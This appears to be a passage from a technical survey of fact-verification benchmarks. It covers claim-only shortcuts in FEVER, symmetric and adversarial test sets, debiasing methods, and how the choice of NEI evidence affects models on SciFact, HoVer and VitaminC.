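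Correcting wrong labels and removing ambiguous items can change which system looks best. On Seo and colleagues' original collection, MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically to check claims against documents, ranked second of nine. After the corrections it fell to fifth, overtaken by o1, a much larger general model from OpenAI, and two other models. On the remaining items, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed 85.3% of the time, compared with 69.2% on the ambiguous ones.

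## Tests that hide the evidence or rewrite it

Re-annotation checks whether a benchmark's labels are right, but a system can predict the right label without using the evidence. To test for this, some researchers hide the evidence or the claim and measure how much of the score remains. Others rewrite the claim or the evidence so that the correct label changes, and check whether the system's prediction changes too.

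### Labels from the claim alone

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained the language model BERT to label FEVER claims without any evidence. This claim-only model was right on 61.7% of the development claims, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The classifier in the original FEVER baseline, which did read evidence, reached 52.1%. NSMN, the University of North Carolina system that won the 2018 competition, reached 69.7%, eight points above the claim-only model.

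A claim-only model returns no sentences, so on its own it can earn points on the FEVER score only for NEI claims. But FEVER also credits sentences the model didn't use to reach its answer, so a claim-only model could be combined with a good search stage. With the TU Darmstadt team's 2018 search, it would score about 56% if errors were spread evenly, close to fourth place in that year's competition.

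To find out what the model had learned, Schuster and colleagues ranked the two-word phrases in the training claims by local mutual information (LMI). For a phrase w and a label l:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

Here p(w, l) is the share of all phrase occurrences that are w in a claim labelled l, p(l | w) is the share of w's occurrences that have that label, and p(l) is the label's overall share. The logarithm is zero if the phrase gives no information about the label. The first factor keeps rare phrases from ranking highest. Suppose a fifth of a million phrase occurrences are in Refuted claims. A phrase that occurs once, in a Refuted claim, predicts the label perfectly but has an LMI of only 1.6 millionths. A phrase that occurs 1,000 times, 830 of them in Refuted claims, has an LMI of about 1,180 millionths.

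The table shows some of the phrases with the highest local mutual information (LMI) for the Refuted label. About 20% of training claims and a third of development claims have that label.

| Phrase | Refuted, training claims | Refuted, development claims |
|---|---|---|
| did not | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | 90% | 96% |
| refused to | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | 88% | 96% |
| only ever | 86% | 82% |

FEVER's organisers discouraged annotators from using "not", but "did not" tops the list, and most of the other phrases look like ways to avoid the word. An annotator who has to contradict "X starred in a film" without "not" can write that X refused to, failed to or has yet to star in one, and few people would write such a sentence for any other reason.

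The cues for the other labels are weaker. "Least one" and "person who" point to Supported, probably because annotators used them to make claims more general, but the association is weaker in the development set. For NEI, the list includes names such as Wyatt Earp and Will Ferrell, which never occur in the development claims, so learning them doesn't help a model there. Schuster and colleagues estimate that 34.3% of Refuted development claims contain a phrase that gives away their label, against 32.8% of Supported and 16.2% of NEI claims.

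A claim-only model could also succeed by using facts it learned in pretraining, such as an actor's birthplace, to reject a false claim. To separate the effect of this knowledge from that of the claims' wording, Schuster and colleagues trained another claim-only classifier, InferSent, twice. One version started with GloVe word vectors, which carry some knowledge of the world because they are learned from a large body of text, and the other started with random vectors. The GloVe version scored 57.3% and the random version 54.1%, so pretrained knowledge added about three points, and the wording of the claims accounts for most of the rest. The comparison is less informative about BERT, which was pretrained on Wikipedia. BERT scored 4.4 points higher than the GloVe version, and that gain could come from facts learned in pretraining or from better use of the wording.

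### The same claim with opposite evidence

Schuster and colleagues then built a test set on which the claim alone does not help predict the label. They took a claim and its evidence from FEVER (for example, the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor) and wrote a new claim and new evidence that have the same relation to each other but state a contrary fact. Pairing each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs.

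| Claim | Evidence describes Roth as | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Roth is an English actor. | English (original) | Supported |
| Tim Roth is an American actor. | American (invented) | Supported |
| Tim Roth is an English actor. | American (invented) | Refuted |
| Tim Roth is an American actor. | English (original) | Refuted |

The full symmetric test set has 956 claim-evidence pairs built from 239 originals. Each claim appears once with each label, and so does each piece of evidence, so a model that reads only the claim or only the evidence gets exactly half the pairs right. Two people labelled 285 of the pairs and agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time.

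All three classifiers that Schuster and colleagues tested did much worse on the new pairs than on FEVER's Supported and Refuted development claims. NSMN fell from 81.8% to 58.7%, BERT from 86.2% to 58.3%, and ESIM, an older neural classifier, from 80.8% to 55.9%.

NSMN had labelled all 239 original pairs correctly, so they probably include more claims than usual whose wording happens to point to the right answer. This can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because ESIM and BERT played no part in the selection and fell even further. The selection also means that if NSMN had relied only on the claim, it would have been right on one of the three new pairs in each group. It would have given the old claim its old label, which is now wrong, and it would have been right once on the new claim, which appears once with each label. It is unclear from the paper whether the reported accuracy includes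 the originals. If it does, 58.7% overall works out at about 45% on the new pairs. Both figures are above a third, so NSMN was using some of the evidence.

A more serious complication is that the invented evidence can contradict the Wikipedia text that BERT learned from. If a model gives a wrong answer when shown a sentence stating that Roth is American, the cause might be a give-away phrase or a remembered fact. Schuster and colleagues argue that a verification system should follow its source either way, because facts change. For example, the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had failed to win Wimbledon was correct until July 2019. Their position is reasonable when the task is to judge whether a claim agrees with a text, although a system that resists a false sentence may sometimes serve its users better.

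Later models lost less accuracy on symmetric pairs. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, Thorne and Vlachos (2020) tested a BERT model trained only on FEVER on part of a larger release of 1,420 symmetric pairs, and it scored 74.8%. After the same kind of training, two versions of ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, scored 81.2% and 87.1% on symmetric pairs. These results come from different releases and training set-ups, but they make it risky to quote BERT's original 28-point drop as a fixed property of FEVER-trained models. The test also covers only the label stage, with evidence supplied and no NEI claims.

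### Training models to ignore the cues

One remedy changes how much each training claim counts. Schuster and colleagues gave every claim an extra weight and calculated, for each phrase, the weighted share of its claims with each label. They chose the weights that minimized the sum of the phrases' largest shares, with a penalty for extreme weights. If 83 of 100 training claims containing "did not" were Refuted, for example, the other 17 would need to count about ten times as much to bring the Refuted share down to a third. In the real data, the weighted share for "did not" fell from 83% to 35%.

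Re-weighting raised BERT's accuracy on the symmetric pairs from 58.3% to 61.6% and ESIM's from 55.9% to 59.3%. On ordinary FEVER claims, BERT lost 1.6 points and ESIM 4.8. Some loss is expected because the development claims contain the same cues as the training claims, so a model that stops using them loses some correct guesses.

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, used a claim-only model for the weighting. Their method, a product of experts, multiplied the main model's probability for each label by the claim-only model's, rescaled the results to add up to 1, and trained the main model on the combined prediction. Suppose a claim contains "failed to", and the claim-only model gives Refuted a probability of 0.9 and the other two labels 0.05 each. If the main model still gives all three labels equal probability, the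 combined prediction for Refuted is also 0.9. When Refuted is the right label, the training loss is small (0.1) and the main model learns little from the example. When the right label is Supported, the loss is 3.0, which pushes the main model to find the answer in the evidence. They discarded the claim-only model after training.

Their other method, debiased focal loss, multiplies the main model's loss by (1 − p)², where p is the claim-only model's probability for the correct label. An example with p = 0.9 gets one hundredth of its normal weight.

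| Training method (BERT) | FEVER development | Symmetric pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.99 | 56.49 |
| Re-weighting phrases | 84.6 | 61.6 |
| Debiased focal loss | 83.07 | 64.02 |
| Product of experts | 86.46 | 66.25 |

Product of experts gained almost ten points without doing worse on ordinary claims. In other tasks it has done worse on ordinary examples. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, explain that giving less weight to examples a shortcut can solve also takes away whatever else the model could have learned from them. Their alternative keeps every example at full weight but trains the model to be less confident where a shortcut would work. All these methods need someone to identify the shortcut first. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, removed that requirement for other language tasks by using a small, weak model to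 find the shortcuts.

Thorne and Vlachos took models trained on FEVER and continued training them on about 700 symmetric pairs. BERT's score rose from 74.8% to 87.1% on held-out symmetric pairs but fell from 86.9% to 78.8% on FEVER, partly because the symmetric pairs have no NEI label. They reduced this drop with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the parameters that matter most for the original task. With it, BERT scored 85.1% on symmetric pairs and 82.2% on FEVER.

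Adding the 700 pairs to FEVER's training data did not lower accuracy on FEVER. On symmetric pairs, it raised BERT's accuracy by about four points and that of RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, from 78.3% to 87.0%. Some of the gain may reflect familiarity with the format, since the test pairs had the same construction as the added pairs.

### SciFact without the claim or the evidence

Wadden and colleagues ran a claim-only test on SciFact, with much less dramatic results. Their model labelled 44.5% of the development examples correctly. Always answering Supported would be right for 124 of the 300 development claims (41.3%), and a three-point gap on a set this small could easily be chance. When given both the claim and the correct evidence sentences, the same kind of model was right 75.7% of the time.

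Wadden and colleagues take this as some reassurance that writing negated claims by hand left no obvious cues. The method of negation probably helped. When a claim and its reversal are both in the dataset, they differ only in the words that give the direction of the effect, so topic words don't predict the label. But the model had only SciFact's small training set to learn from, and it might have missed a subtle cue, such as a claim that contradicts common medical knowledge. The result is stronger evidence against cues as strong as FEVER's "refused to" than against weaker ones.

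Wadden and colleagues also hid the claim and trained a model to pick rationale sentences from the abstract alone. It reached an F1 of 60.5, against 72.1 for the model that also saw the claim. They call this result poor and conclude that a model needs the claim to identify the evidence, but the abstract-only model's score was 84% as high. Rationales are mostly sentences that report a finding, and an abstract has only a few of those. A model that learns to spot openings like "Our results indicate" can often choose the annotated sentence without seeing the claim.

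A high sentence-selection score on SciFact is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a system can match a claim to its evidence. But the model in this experiment was given the right abstract, whereas in the full task a system must also find that abstract, which requires the claim. The abstract-only model also got 53.3% of labels right, nine points more than the claim-only model, perhaps partly because of how the training data supplies text for NoInfo pairs.

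### Claims written to break systems

The FEVER 2.0 competition in 2019 kept the evidence real and changed the claims. In its three phases, "builders" submitted verification systems, "breakers" wrote claims to make them fail, and "fixers" used those claims to improve the systems.

In *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, Thorne and Vlachos (2019) wrote 65 rules as an example for breakers to improve on. The rules rewrite common types of FEVER claim without changing the evidence needed. Some rephrase a claim and keep its label, and others negate it and reverse the label. For example, the claim that Phillip D'Antoni directed *Bullitt* is Refuted because he was the film's producer. Rephrased as "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt", it stays Refuted. Negated as "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni", it becomes Supported.

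The rules produced 29,495 new claims from 2,708 development claims, and six systems lost between 11 and 29 points of label accuracy on them. The loss came mostly from the label stage, since search recall fell by only about six points for the 2018 winner. Even with the correct evidence supplied, the original baseline's classifier fell from 88.5% to 48.9% on claims that the rules had both negated and rephrased. This fits with the classifier relying on give-away phrases, because negated claims were usually labelled Refuted in training, but the negation of a Refuted claim is Supported.

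The systems failed in different ways. TU Darmstadt's system, Athene, labeled most of the rewritten claims Supported. Papelo's system, which came first in a trial ranking, mostly answered NEI. Thorne et al., in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, later found these hand-written rules more effective than an automatic paraphrasing method.

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*, scored breakers by potency and systems by resilience:

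potency = share of correct claims × average of (1 − FEVER score) over all systems

resilience = average FEVER score over all attacks, weighted by each attack's share of correct claims

A "correct" claim is grammatical, properly labelled and within the guidelines, so breakers couldn't win by submitting nonsense.

| System | FEVER score, 2018 test set | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Papelo | 57.36 | 37.31 |
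| UCLMR | 62.52 | 35.83 |
| DOMLIN | 68.46 | 35.82 |
| CUNLP | 67.08 | 32.92 |
| UNC | 64.21 | 30.47 |
| Athene | 61.58 | 25.35 |
| GPLSI | 58.07 | 19.63 |
| Baseline | 27.45 | 11.06 |

Breakers had to submit equal numbers of claims with each label, so a program that always answered NEI would have had a resilience of roughly 33%. Only three of the eight systems did better. Papelo may have ranked first partly because it often answered NEI. DOMLIN, the best system on ordinary claims, lost nearly half its score on the breakers' claims.

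TMLab submitted the most potent attack. A version of the language model GPT-2 wrote most of its claims from pairs of linked Wikipedia pages. The attack's potency was 66.83% and 84.81% of its claims were correct, so the average system scored about 21% on them. Other attacks required arithmetic or several pages of evidence. CUNLP, which entered both a system and an attack, changed dates such as "in 2001" to "4 years before 2005", and systems averaged 27.53% on these claims. Every system scored zero on 38 claims that compared the sizes of places.

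Many of these failures were not caused by give-away phrases. On one set of nine paraphrased claims, the systems averaged 43% on labels but zero on the FEVER score, because none of them found the right evidence. A low resilience score can therefore reflect poor search, poor arithmetic, reliance on wording or a mix of these, and the competition's totals don't show how much each contributed. CUNLP, the only fixer, added a better search for multi-page evidence and rules for dates. Its resilience rose by 3.69 points to 36.61%, and its ordinary FEVER score rose by 1.72 points.

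### Evidence from Wikipedia's own edits

Wikipedia's edit history contains naturally occurring pairs of nearly identical sentences that differ in a fact. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, collected about 200 million revisions and used a classifier to find sentences whose facts seemed to have changed. Annotators examined 304,671 of these and found a factual change in 107,056. For each change, where possible, they wrote one claim that the old sentence supports and the new one refutes, and another for which the reverse is true.

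One revision used in VitaminC raised Toyota's cumulative sales of Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. Annotators wrote one claim that sales were below 5 million and another that they were above it. They avoided copying the exact figures because a system could then match the numbers without comparing them. The revisions produced 325,724 pairs of claim and evidence. Another 163,180 pairs, about a third of the dataset, came from FEVER and use invented evidence like that of the symmetric set.

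The table shows the accuracy of the two ALBERT models on several tests. The last column gives the share of FEVER claims for which each model changed its answer when given evidence pointing the other way.

| Model and training data | FEVER | Real edits | Symmetric | FEVER 2.0 claims | Changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, FEVER only | 95.07 | 54.78 | 81.18 | 62.01 | 55.53 |
| Base, with VitaminC | 94.24 | 86.26 | 91.57 | 68.80 | 85.89 |
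| Extra-large, FEVER only | 96.47 | 58.56 | 87.08 | 72.58 | 64.59 |
| Extra-large, with VitaminC | 96.05 | 88.87 | 94.80 | 80.94 | 90.94 |

A model trained only on FEVER gave the same answer to opposite evidence in more than a third of cases. Adding VitaminC to the training data mostly fixed this and lowered the FEVER score by less than a point. The gains on real edits and symmetric pairs come partly from training on the same kind of example. The seven- to eight-point gains on the FEVER 2.0 claims are better evidence of a general improvement, because other people wrote those claims for a different purpose.

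Schuster and colleagues also tried GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt and found it much less sensitive to changed evidence than their trained models. Newer language models do better. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on the VitaminC revisions that change a number. Without any further training, it labelled 90.96% of 11,887 examples correctly. In 5,227 pairs, the same claim appeared with two versions of a sentence that differed only in a number, and the model labelled both correctly in 84.25% of the pairs. A model that ignored the evidence would have scored zero, because the two versions require opposite labels.

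A model not trained on FEVER's labels has had less chance to learn which phrases in the claims give away the label. This is consistent with Qwen answering NEI whenever Chen and Li withheld the evidence.

Further training can bring the problem back in another form. Aarnes and Setty trained Qwen3-8B on claims from another dataset, QuanTemp, with the numbers altered. It became much better at rejecting altered claims, but its accuracy on VitaminC fell to 78.35%, and it got both versions right in only 54.45% of pairs. It accepted evidence of $24.9 million as support for the claim that a film "grossed more than $25 million", apparently because it had learned to check whether two numbers were close. Training on VitaminC instead raised accuracy there to 98.05% but gave only 80.86% on QuanTemp. Training on both gave about 98% on each.

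Larger models also made errors on the altered claims. On true claims that Aarnes and Setty had made false, GPT-5.4 Pro averaged 73.96% accuracy, and most of its errors came from claims in which "#" symbols hid the number. It was right on only 17% of those, compared with 86% to 93% of the claims in which they had rewritten the number, turned it into a range or replaced it with another. Aarnes and Setty label the claims with hidden numbers False, although a FEVER annotator might well have flagged them as too vague to check.

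## Tests of whether the given evidence is enough

A system that reads its evidence correctly can still give the wrong verdict if the evidence doesn't settle the claim. Researchers have tested how much the annotated sentences leave out, whether claims require a system to combine several of them, and what a system has to recognise before it answers NEI.

### A sentence without its document

One SciFact claim is "Low saturated fat diets have adverse effects on the development of infants". The rationale reports that children "in the intervention group" developed at least as well as the control group. This refutes the claim only if the intervention was a low saturated fat diet, and that information is elsewhere in the abstract. VeriSci, the SciFact baseline, got this claim wrong. Wadden and colleagues list coreference, which is working out what a phrase like "the intervention group" refers to,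 among five abilities that would have corrected its mistakes.

The annotator could read the whole abstract, but VeriSci's label stage receives only the selected sentences.

Wadden and colleagues tried giving the classifier the whole abstract as a remedy, using Longformer, a language model designed for long inputs, but it did worse than the version that read selected sentences. They suspected that it had trouble finding the relevant part. Thorne and colleagues had a similar result on FEVER. Their best classifier labelled 80.82% of development claims correctly when it read the annotated sentences, but only 63.68% when it read the full introductions of the right pages.

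*MultiVerS*, a later system from Wadden's group, made the idea work. It also uses Longformer to process the claim and the whole abstract, but it predicts the label and the rationale sentences from the same encoding. Training on both tasks at once may help the model find the relevant part. The long input also matters, because 27.4% of SciFact's claim-abstract pairs exceed the 512-token limit of ordinary models of the time. When the researchers replaced Longformer with such a model, abstract-level F1 fell from 72.5 to 67.6.

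They compared three versions of the system to see what the surrounding text contributes. They also had an annotator sort 128 claim-abstract pairs from the test set by whether the rationale justified the label on its own. The rationale was enough in 82 pairs, and the rest of the abstract was needed in the other 46. The last two columns of the table give F1 on these pairs when the system is given the right abstract.

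| What the label stage reads | SciFact test set, F1 | Rationale enough alone | Rationale needs context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole abstract, in training and testing | 72.5 | 84.5 | 72.7 |
| Rationale sentences, in training and testing | 70.9 | 90.7 | 70.0 |
| Whole abstract in training, sentences in testing | 60.3 | 68.7 | 23.1 |

The third version matched SciFact's label on only six of the 46 pairs that need context, mostly because it answered NoInfo, which was the right answer for the text it was given. The second version matched 28 of the 46 from the same kind of incomplete sentences. Its training data paired such sentences with firm labels, so it had learned to answer without the missing information. For example, the rationale for a claim about errors in giving drugs through a peripheral IV line reports that most errors occurred with bolus doses, but not what kind of errors they were.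 A classifier that answers Supported from that sentence alone is assuming the kind of error, and SciFact's scoring counts its answer as correct.

Reading the whole abstract brought little measurable gain once the system had SciFact's full training set. The 1.6-point lead over the second version is smaller than the three-point standard deviation that Wadden and colleagues found for their baseline, and both versions labelled 28 of the 46 context-dependent pairs correctly. The lead was much larger without any SciFact training data (46.7 against 22.5), but part of it came from how the second version was trained. Some of the other training data had no annotated rationales, so the researchers had a program choose sentences for the second version to learn from, and on SciFact the program's first choice was a real rationale sentence only about half the time.

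Annotators also disagree about which sentences count as evidence. For *MultiVerS*, two experts independently marked 151 pairs. Scored against the first, the second had an F1 of 89.1 on labels but only 67.4 on sentences. The system scored 75.0 on sentences, probably because it had learned the dataset's usual choices better than a second expert had.

### Claims that need several pages

About 17% of FEVER's claims need more than one sentence of evidence. Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020) reported in *HoVer* that more than 87% need only one Wikipedia article, so a system that never combines pages can still score well on FEVER. They also argued that a claim needing two pages is not necessarily hard, because a system can find each page separately if the claim's own words lead to both. The claim about the Rodney King riots may be an example, since a search for "most populous county in the USA"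 could find the Los Angeles County page without the page about the riots.

Jiang and colleagues wanted claims for which a system must read one page before it can find another. They started from HotpotQA, whose questions each need two Wikipedia articles, and had crowd workers turn questions and answers into statements. One statement was that the racing driver Patrick Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion, a car introduced for model year 2006, in a NASCAR series. Checking it takes the pages about the driver and the car. A worker then replaced Carpentier's name with "The Rookie of The Year in the 1997 CART season". This adds the page about that season, and a system can't search for Carpentier until it has found out who the rookie was. A version that needs four pages also replaces "the Ford Fusion" with the model of car that another driver, Trevor Bayne, drives.

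Jiang and colleagues' dataset has 26,171 claims. Claims that need evidence from four pages average 31.6 tokens, compared with 9.4 for FEVER's claims. To make unsupported claims, workers negated claims or made them more general or more specific, and programs swapped words and names. Because Schuster and colleagues had shown that negation words help predict labels in FEVER, Jiang and colleagues kept only some of the negated claims, 60% of which contain no explicit negation word.

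Longer claims made HoVer's labels less reliable. For the claim "Christian Bale starred in a 2010 movie directed by an American director", the evidence named the English director of a 2010 film Bale was in. The right label is NEI, because Bale could have appeared in another film that year, but workers often missed such points and were misled by the apparent contradiction. In a check of 100 claims, another annotator's label matched the majority's only 63% of the time. Jiang and colleagues merged Refuted and NEI into one label, Not Supported, which raised the match to 90%. HoVer tests multi-page search better than FEVER does, but because of the merged label it can't show whether a system can tell a false claim from one that the evidence doesn't settle.

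Finding the evidence was harder for claims that need more pages. Among supported development claims, the 100 pages closest by TF-IDF included every needed page for 80% of claims that need two pages, 39% of those that need three, and 16% of those that need four. Jiang and colleagues' full baseline used the same search followed by three BERT models. It got the right label and found at least one annotated sentence from every needed page for 14.9% of claims in the development set and 15.32% in the test set. On 100 sampled claims, people scored 81%.

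A version of the baseline whose label stage had trained on retrieved evidence labeled 73.7% of the claims correctly, but scored only 14.5% when it also had to find evidence from every page. It therefore got the label right without complete evidence for about 59% of the claims. A model given only the claim got 63.7% right, against 50% for guessing, and a model given all the annotated evidence got 81.2%. Some of the baseline's correct labels must have come from the claim's wording or partial evidence, and for a Not Supported claim, finding no evidence also points to the right label.

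### Stand-in evidence for NEI claims

FEVER has no evidence sentences for NotEnoughInfo claims, though the later FEVEROUS does. So to train their classifier, Thorne and colleagues paired these claims with either random sentences or sentences from the page closest to the claim. Random sentences gave a lower FEVER score but higher accuracy in the oracle setting.

| Stand-in evidence for NEI | Oracle setting | Full system, FEVER score |
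|---|---|---|
| Random sentence | 88.00% | 23.53% |
| Sentence from the closest page | 80.82% | 32.57% |

The NEI claims in the oracle test also needed stand-in evidence. If the same method chose this evidence in training and in the test, the classifier only had to notice that a sentence was off the subject, which did not prepare it for the related sentences that a search returns. A simpler classifier's oracle accuracy also rose with random sentences (from 65.13% to 73.81%), but its FEVER score hardly changed instead of falling.

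Each NoInfo claim in SciFact comes with a cited abstract, and Wadden and colleagues gave the classifier the sentences in that abstract that shared the most words with the claim. This is closer to what a search returns, though it is one of several methods.

Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, tested how much the method matters. They made five versions of a SciFact dataset with the same Supported and Refuted examples and changed only the evidence for the NEI claims:

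- **Placeholder:** a fixed marker in place of any evidence.
- **Position-biased:** sentences outside the rationale, taken from predictable places in a document.
- **Random:** text about something else.
- **Near-miss:** text that BM25, the word-matching search method, ranks highly for the claim but that doesn't settle it.
- **Cited:** text from a cited abstract that isn't part of a rationale.

DeBERTa was trained on each version and tested on all five. Each test set had 76 Supported, 40 Refuted and 61 NEI examples. The table gives F1 for the NEI label, and its last column gives the share of 54 human-checked hard cases that the model recognised as NEI.

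| Trained on | Placeholder | Position-biased | Random | Near-miss | Cited | Human-checked cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Position-biased | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 | 0.216 |
| Near-miss | 0.725 | 0.652 | 0.676 | 0.675 | 0.561 | 0.691 |
| Cited | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.508 | 0.578 | 0.679 |

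The model trained on placeholders scored perfectly when tested on placeholders but recognised none of the 54 hard cases as NEI. It labelled 87% of them Supported and gave NEI an average probability of 1.3%. RoBERTa and SciBERT, a model trained on scientific text, also went from a perfect score to zero on near-miss and cited evidence, in all five training runs of each model. A model trained on random text, the counterpart of FEVER's random sentences, did only a little better on the hard cases. The model trained on near-miss evidence recognised 69.1% of them.

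Two people checked 250 near-miss and cited candidates for the hard cases and found that 14 of the passages supported the claim and 13 refuted it. Anyone who builds hard NEI examples automatically with similar methods can therefore expect about one in ten to have the wrong label. Of the 223 valid examples, 195 were hard, with text that was related to the claim but insufficient, and 54 of those were in the test set.

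The model trained on position-biased evidence may have learned to rely on passage length. The average lengths that Qiu and colleagues report imply that position-biased passages have about 22 tokens, compared with about 265 for the evidence in Supported and Refuted examples. A second test fits this explanation. It used 114 short passages, averaging about 24 tokens, from the same documents as the real evidence, but these passages did not settle the claim. The models trained on position-biased evidence labelled every one NEI. But when SciBERT and RoBERTa received the real evidence for the same claims, they were right less than 1% of the time, so they were probably answering NEI to any short passage.

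Training on a mixture of evidence helped. Recall on the 54 hard cases was 17.8% after training on the three easy kinds of evidence, 77.0% after training on near-miss and cited evidence, and 91.5% after training on all five kinds. The model trained on all five still had an NEI F1 of about 0.80 on near-miss and cited evidence and 0.90 on the easier kinds, so a single average would not show this weakness.

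Qiu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general language model that generates text, both without further training and after fine-tuning it on about 830 examples with different NEI evidence.

| Qwen2.5-7B | NEI F1, near-miss and cited | Human-checked cases | F1 for Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.793 | 0.963 | 0.532 |
| Fine-tuned on placeholders | 0.054 | 0.011 | 0.645 |
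| Fine-tuned on near-miss and cited | 0.834 | 0.900 | 0.784 |
| Fine-tuned on all five kinds | 0.817 | 0.856 | 0.795 |

Without fine-tuning, Qwen recognised nearly all the hard cases, partly because it answered NEI too often. It labelled 45.3% of examples NEI, compared with a true share of 34.5%, and only 9.3% Refuted, compared with a true share of 22.6%. Fine-tuning on placeholders removed the ability to recognise hard cases in every run. Fine-tuning on all five kinds lowered recall on the hard cases, but the model's mix of answers then nearly matched the true one, so it was better at choosing among the three labels.

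Qiu and colleagues included the training set of placeholders as an extreme case. The 54 cases are enough to distinguish 0% from 69% but not to rank methods with similar scores. The researchers tested only one generative model because another, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, changed its answers too much when they reordered the labels in the prompt. In a smaller check on a subset of FEVER, a simple word-frequency classifier trained on placeholders fell from 1.000 to zero on near-miss evidence. That classifier was weak even when trained on near-miss evidence, with an F1 of only 0.373. In another small check, on HoVer claims with one needed fact removed, a model trained on placeholders also scored zero, but nobody had checked by hand that the remaining evidence was insufficient.

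### Removing part of sufficient evidence

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, started with evidence that settles a claim and removed part of it. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC. A program then removed either a whole sentence or an optional phrase, such as a date, a number or an adverb, from the evidence in test examples that all three models had labelled correctly. The text stayed grammatical when optional phrases were removed. The page title stayed in front of each sentence, so an unexplained "he" did not count as missing information.

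They sorted the shortened examples by the three models' predictions and took 1,000 of each kind: those where all three still predicted a firm verdict, those where all three switched to NEI, and those where the predictions differed. Crowd workers then judged whether the remaining evidence was enough. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.81, higher than FEVER's 0.68.

When all three models switched to NEI, the workers agreed in 972 of 1,000 cases. When all three kept their verdict, treating the evidence as still sufficient, the workers found it insufficient in 430 of 1,000. This 43% error rate is not the share of all gaps that the models miss, because Atanasova and colleagues chose equal numbers of cases from each group. They suspect that the models relied on patterns in the claims or on facts from pretraining.

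The models had more trouble with missing sentences than with missing phrases. Among the FEVER examples where all three models kept their verdict, the remaining evidence was insufficient in 119 of 200 cases when a sentence was removed and in 51 of 200 when a phrase was removed. For HoVer the figures were 156 and 55. A model that reaches the right verdict on a claim with several evidence sentences may therefore not be combining them. The annotated evidence also sometimes includes sentences that the claim doesn't need. In 166 of the 600 FEVER examples with a sentence removed, the workers found the rest sufficient, though that share depends on how the researchers sampled.

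Of the types of phrase removed from the evidence, the models detected missing dates most often (63% of cases) and missing adverbs least often (21%). Some of the errors on adverbs may be disagreements about how strictly to read a claim. For example, without "heavily", the evidence for the claim "Richard Rutowski heavily revised the screenplay for Natural Born Killers" shows only that Rutowski revised it, and FEVER's standard of strong reason to believe doesn't settle whether that is enough. ALBERT was the best at detecting missing information but the worst at accepting evidence that was still sufficient, and BERT was the reverse.

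Atanasova and colleagues used the models' reliable agreement on NEI to make extra training data without further annotation. They removed parts of the training evidence, and if two of the models classified what remained as insufficient, they used it as an NEI example to train the third. They also took a sentence from the evidence document that shared many words with the claim but did not settle it. They used this sentence alone as another NEI example, much like Qiu and colleagues' near-miss evidence, and also added it to the real evidence to make an example with the original label. On the shortened examples, RoBERTa's F1 rose from 59.10 to 69.58 for FEVER, and BERT's rose from 58.15 to 74.98 for HoVer. Scores on the ordinary test sets also rose, but by less than a point for FEVER, whose test set contains few cases that would reveal the difference.

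### NEI verdicts from a current system

Newer systems also make the opposite mistake. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) ran a 9-billion-parameter language model on 293 claims from FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims with evidence from the web. They first gave the system small stores of annotator-chosen evidence, with about 50 passages for each Wikipedia dataset. One search found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any.

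The system still answered NEI for 34 claims that should have been Supported or Refuted, and the model had complete evidence for 33 of them. Of those 33, the model itself answered NEI for 15. For the other 18 it answered Supported or Refuted, and validation rules changed the verdict to NEI. One rule accepts a verdict of Supported only if the model has also marked at least one passage as supporting the claim. For a FEVER claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, the model found the right sentence, reasoned that the claim was refuted and marked the sentence as refuting it. It then entered "supported" as its verdict, and the rule changed that to NEI. Someone counting NEI answers would mistake this slip for a judgement that the evidence was insufficient. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave the same evidence to ten models from eight families, they again found both unnecessary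 NEI answers and verdicts that the rules had changed.

They then replaced the small stores with the full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages, and accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. On the Wikipedia datasets, the drop was on the NEI claims. A small store built from annotated evidence contains nothing chosen for those claims, so the model probably saw mostly unrelated text, as in Qiu and colleagues' random condition. The full Wikipedia contains passages on the same subject, which a model can mistake for evidence. It also contains real evidence that FEVER's annotators missed, as the re-annotation after the 2018 competition showed for 87 NEI claims. A model that finds this missed evidence also loses accuracy, because the label is wrong.

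## SciFact-Open: the same claims against 500,000 abstracts

A search of SciFact's 5,183 abstracts returns few that look like evidence but aren't. Wadden and colleagues built SciFact-Open to test the best SciFact systems on a corpus about a hundred times larger. It reuses 279 of the 300 claims in SciFact's test set, keeps their original evidence, and adds human-confirmed evidence from the larger corpus. The team dropped the other 21 claims because they lacked data about their source articles, and realised only later that it hadn't needed that data.

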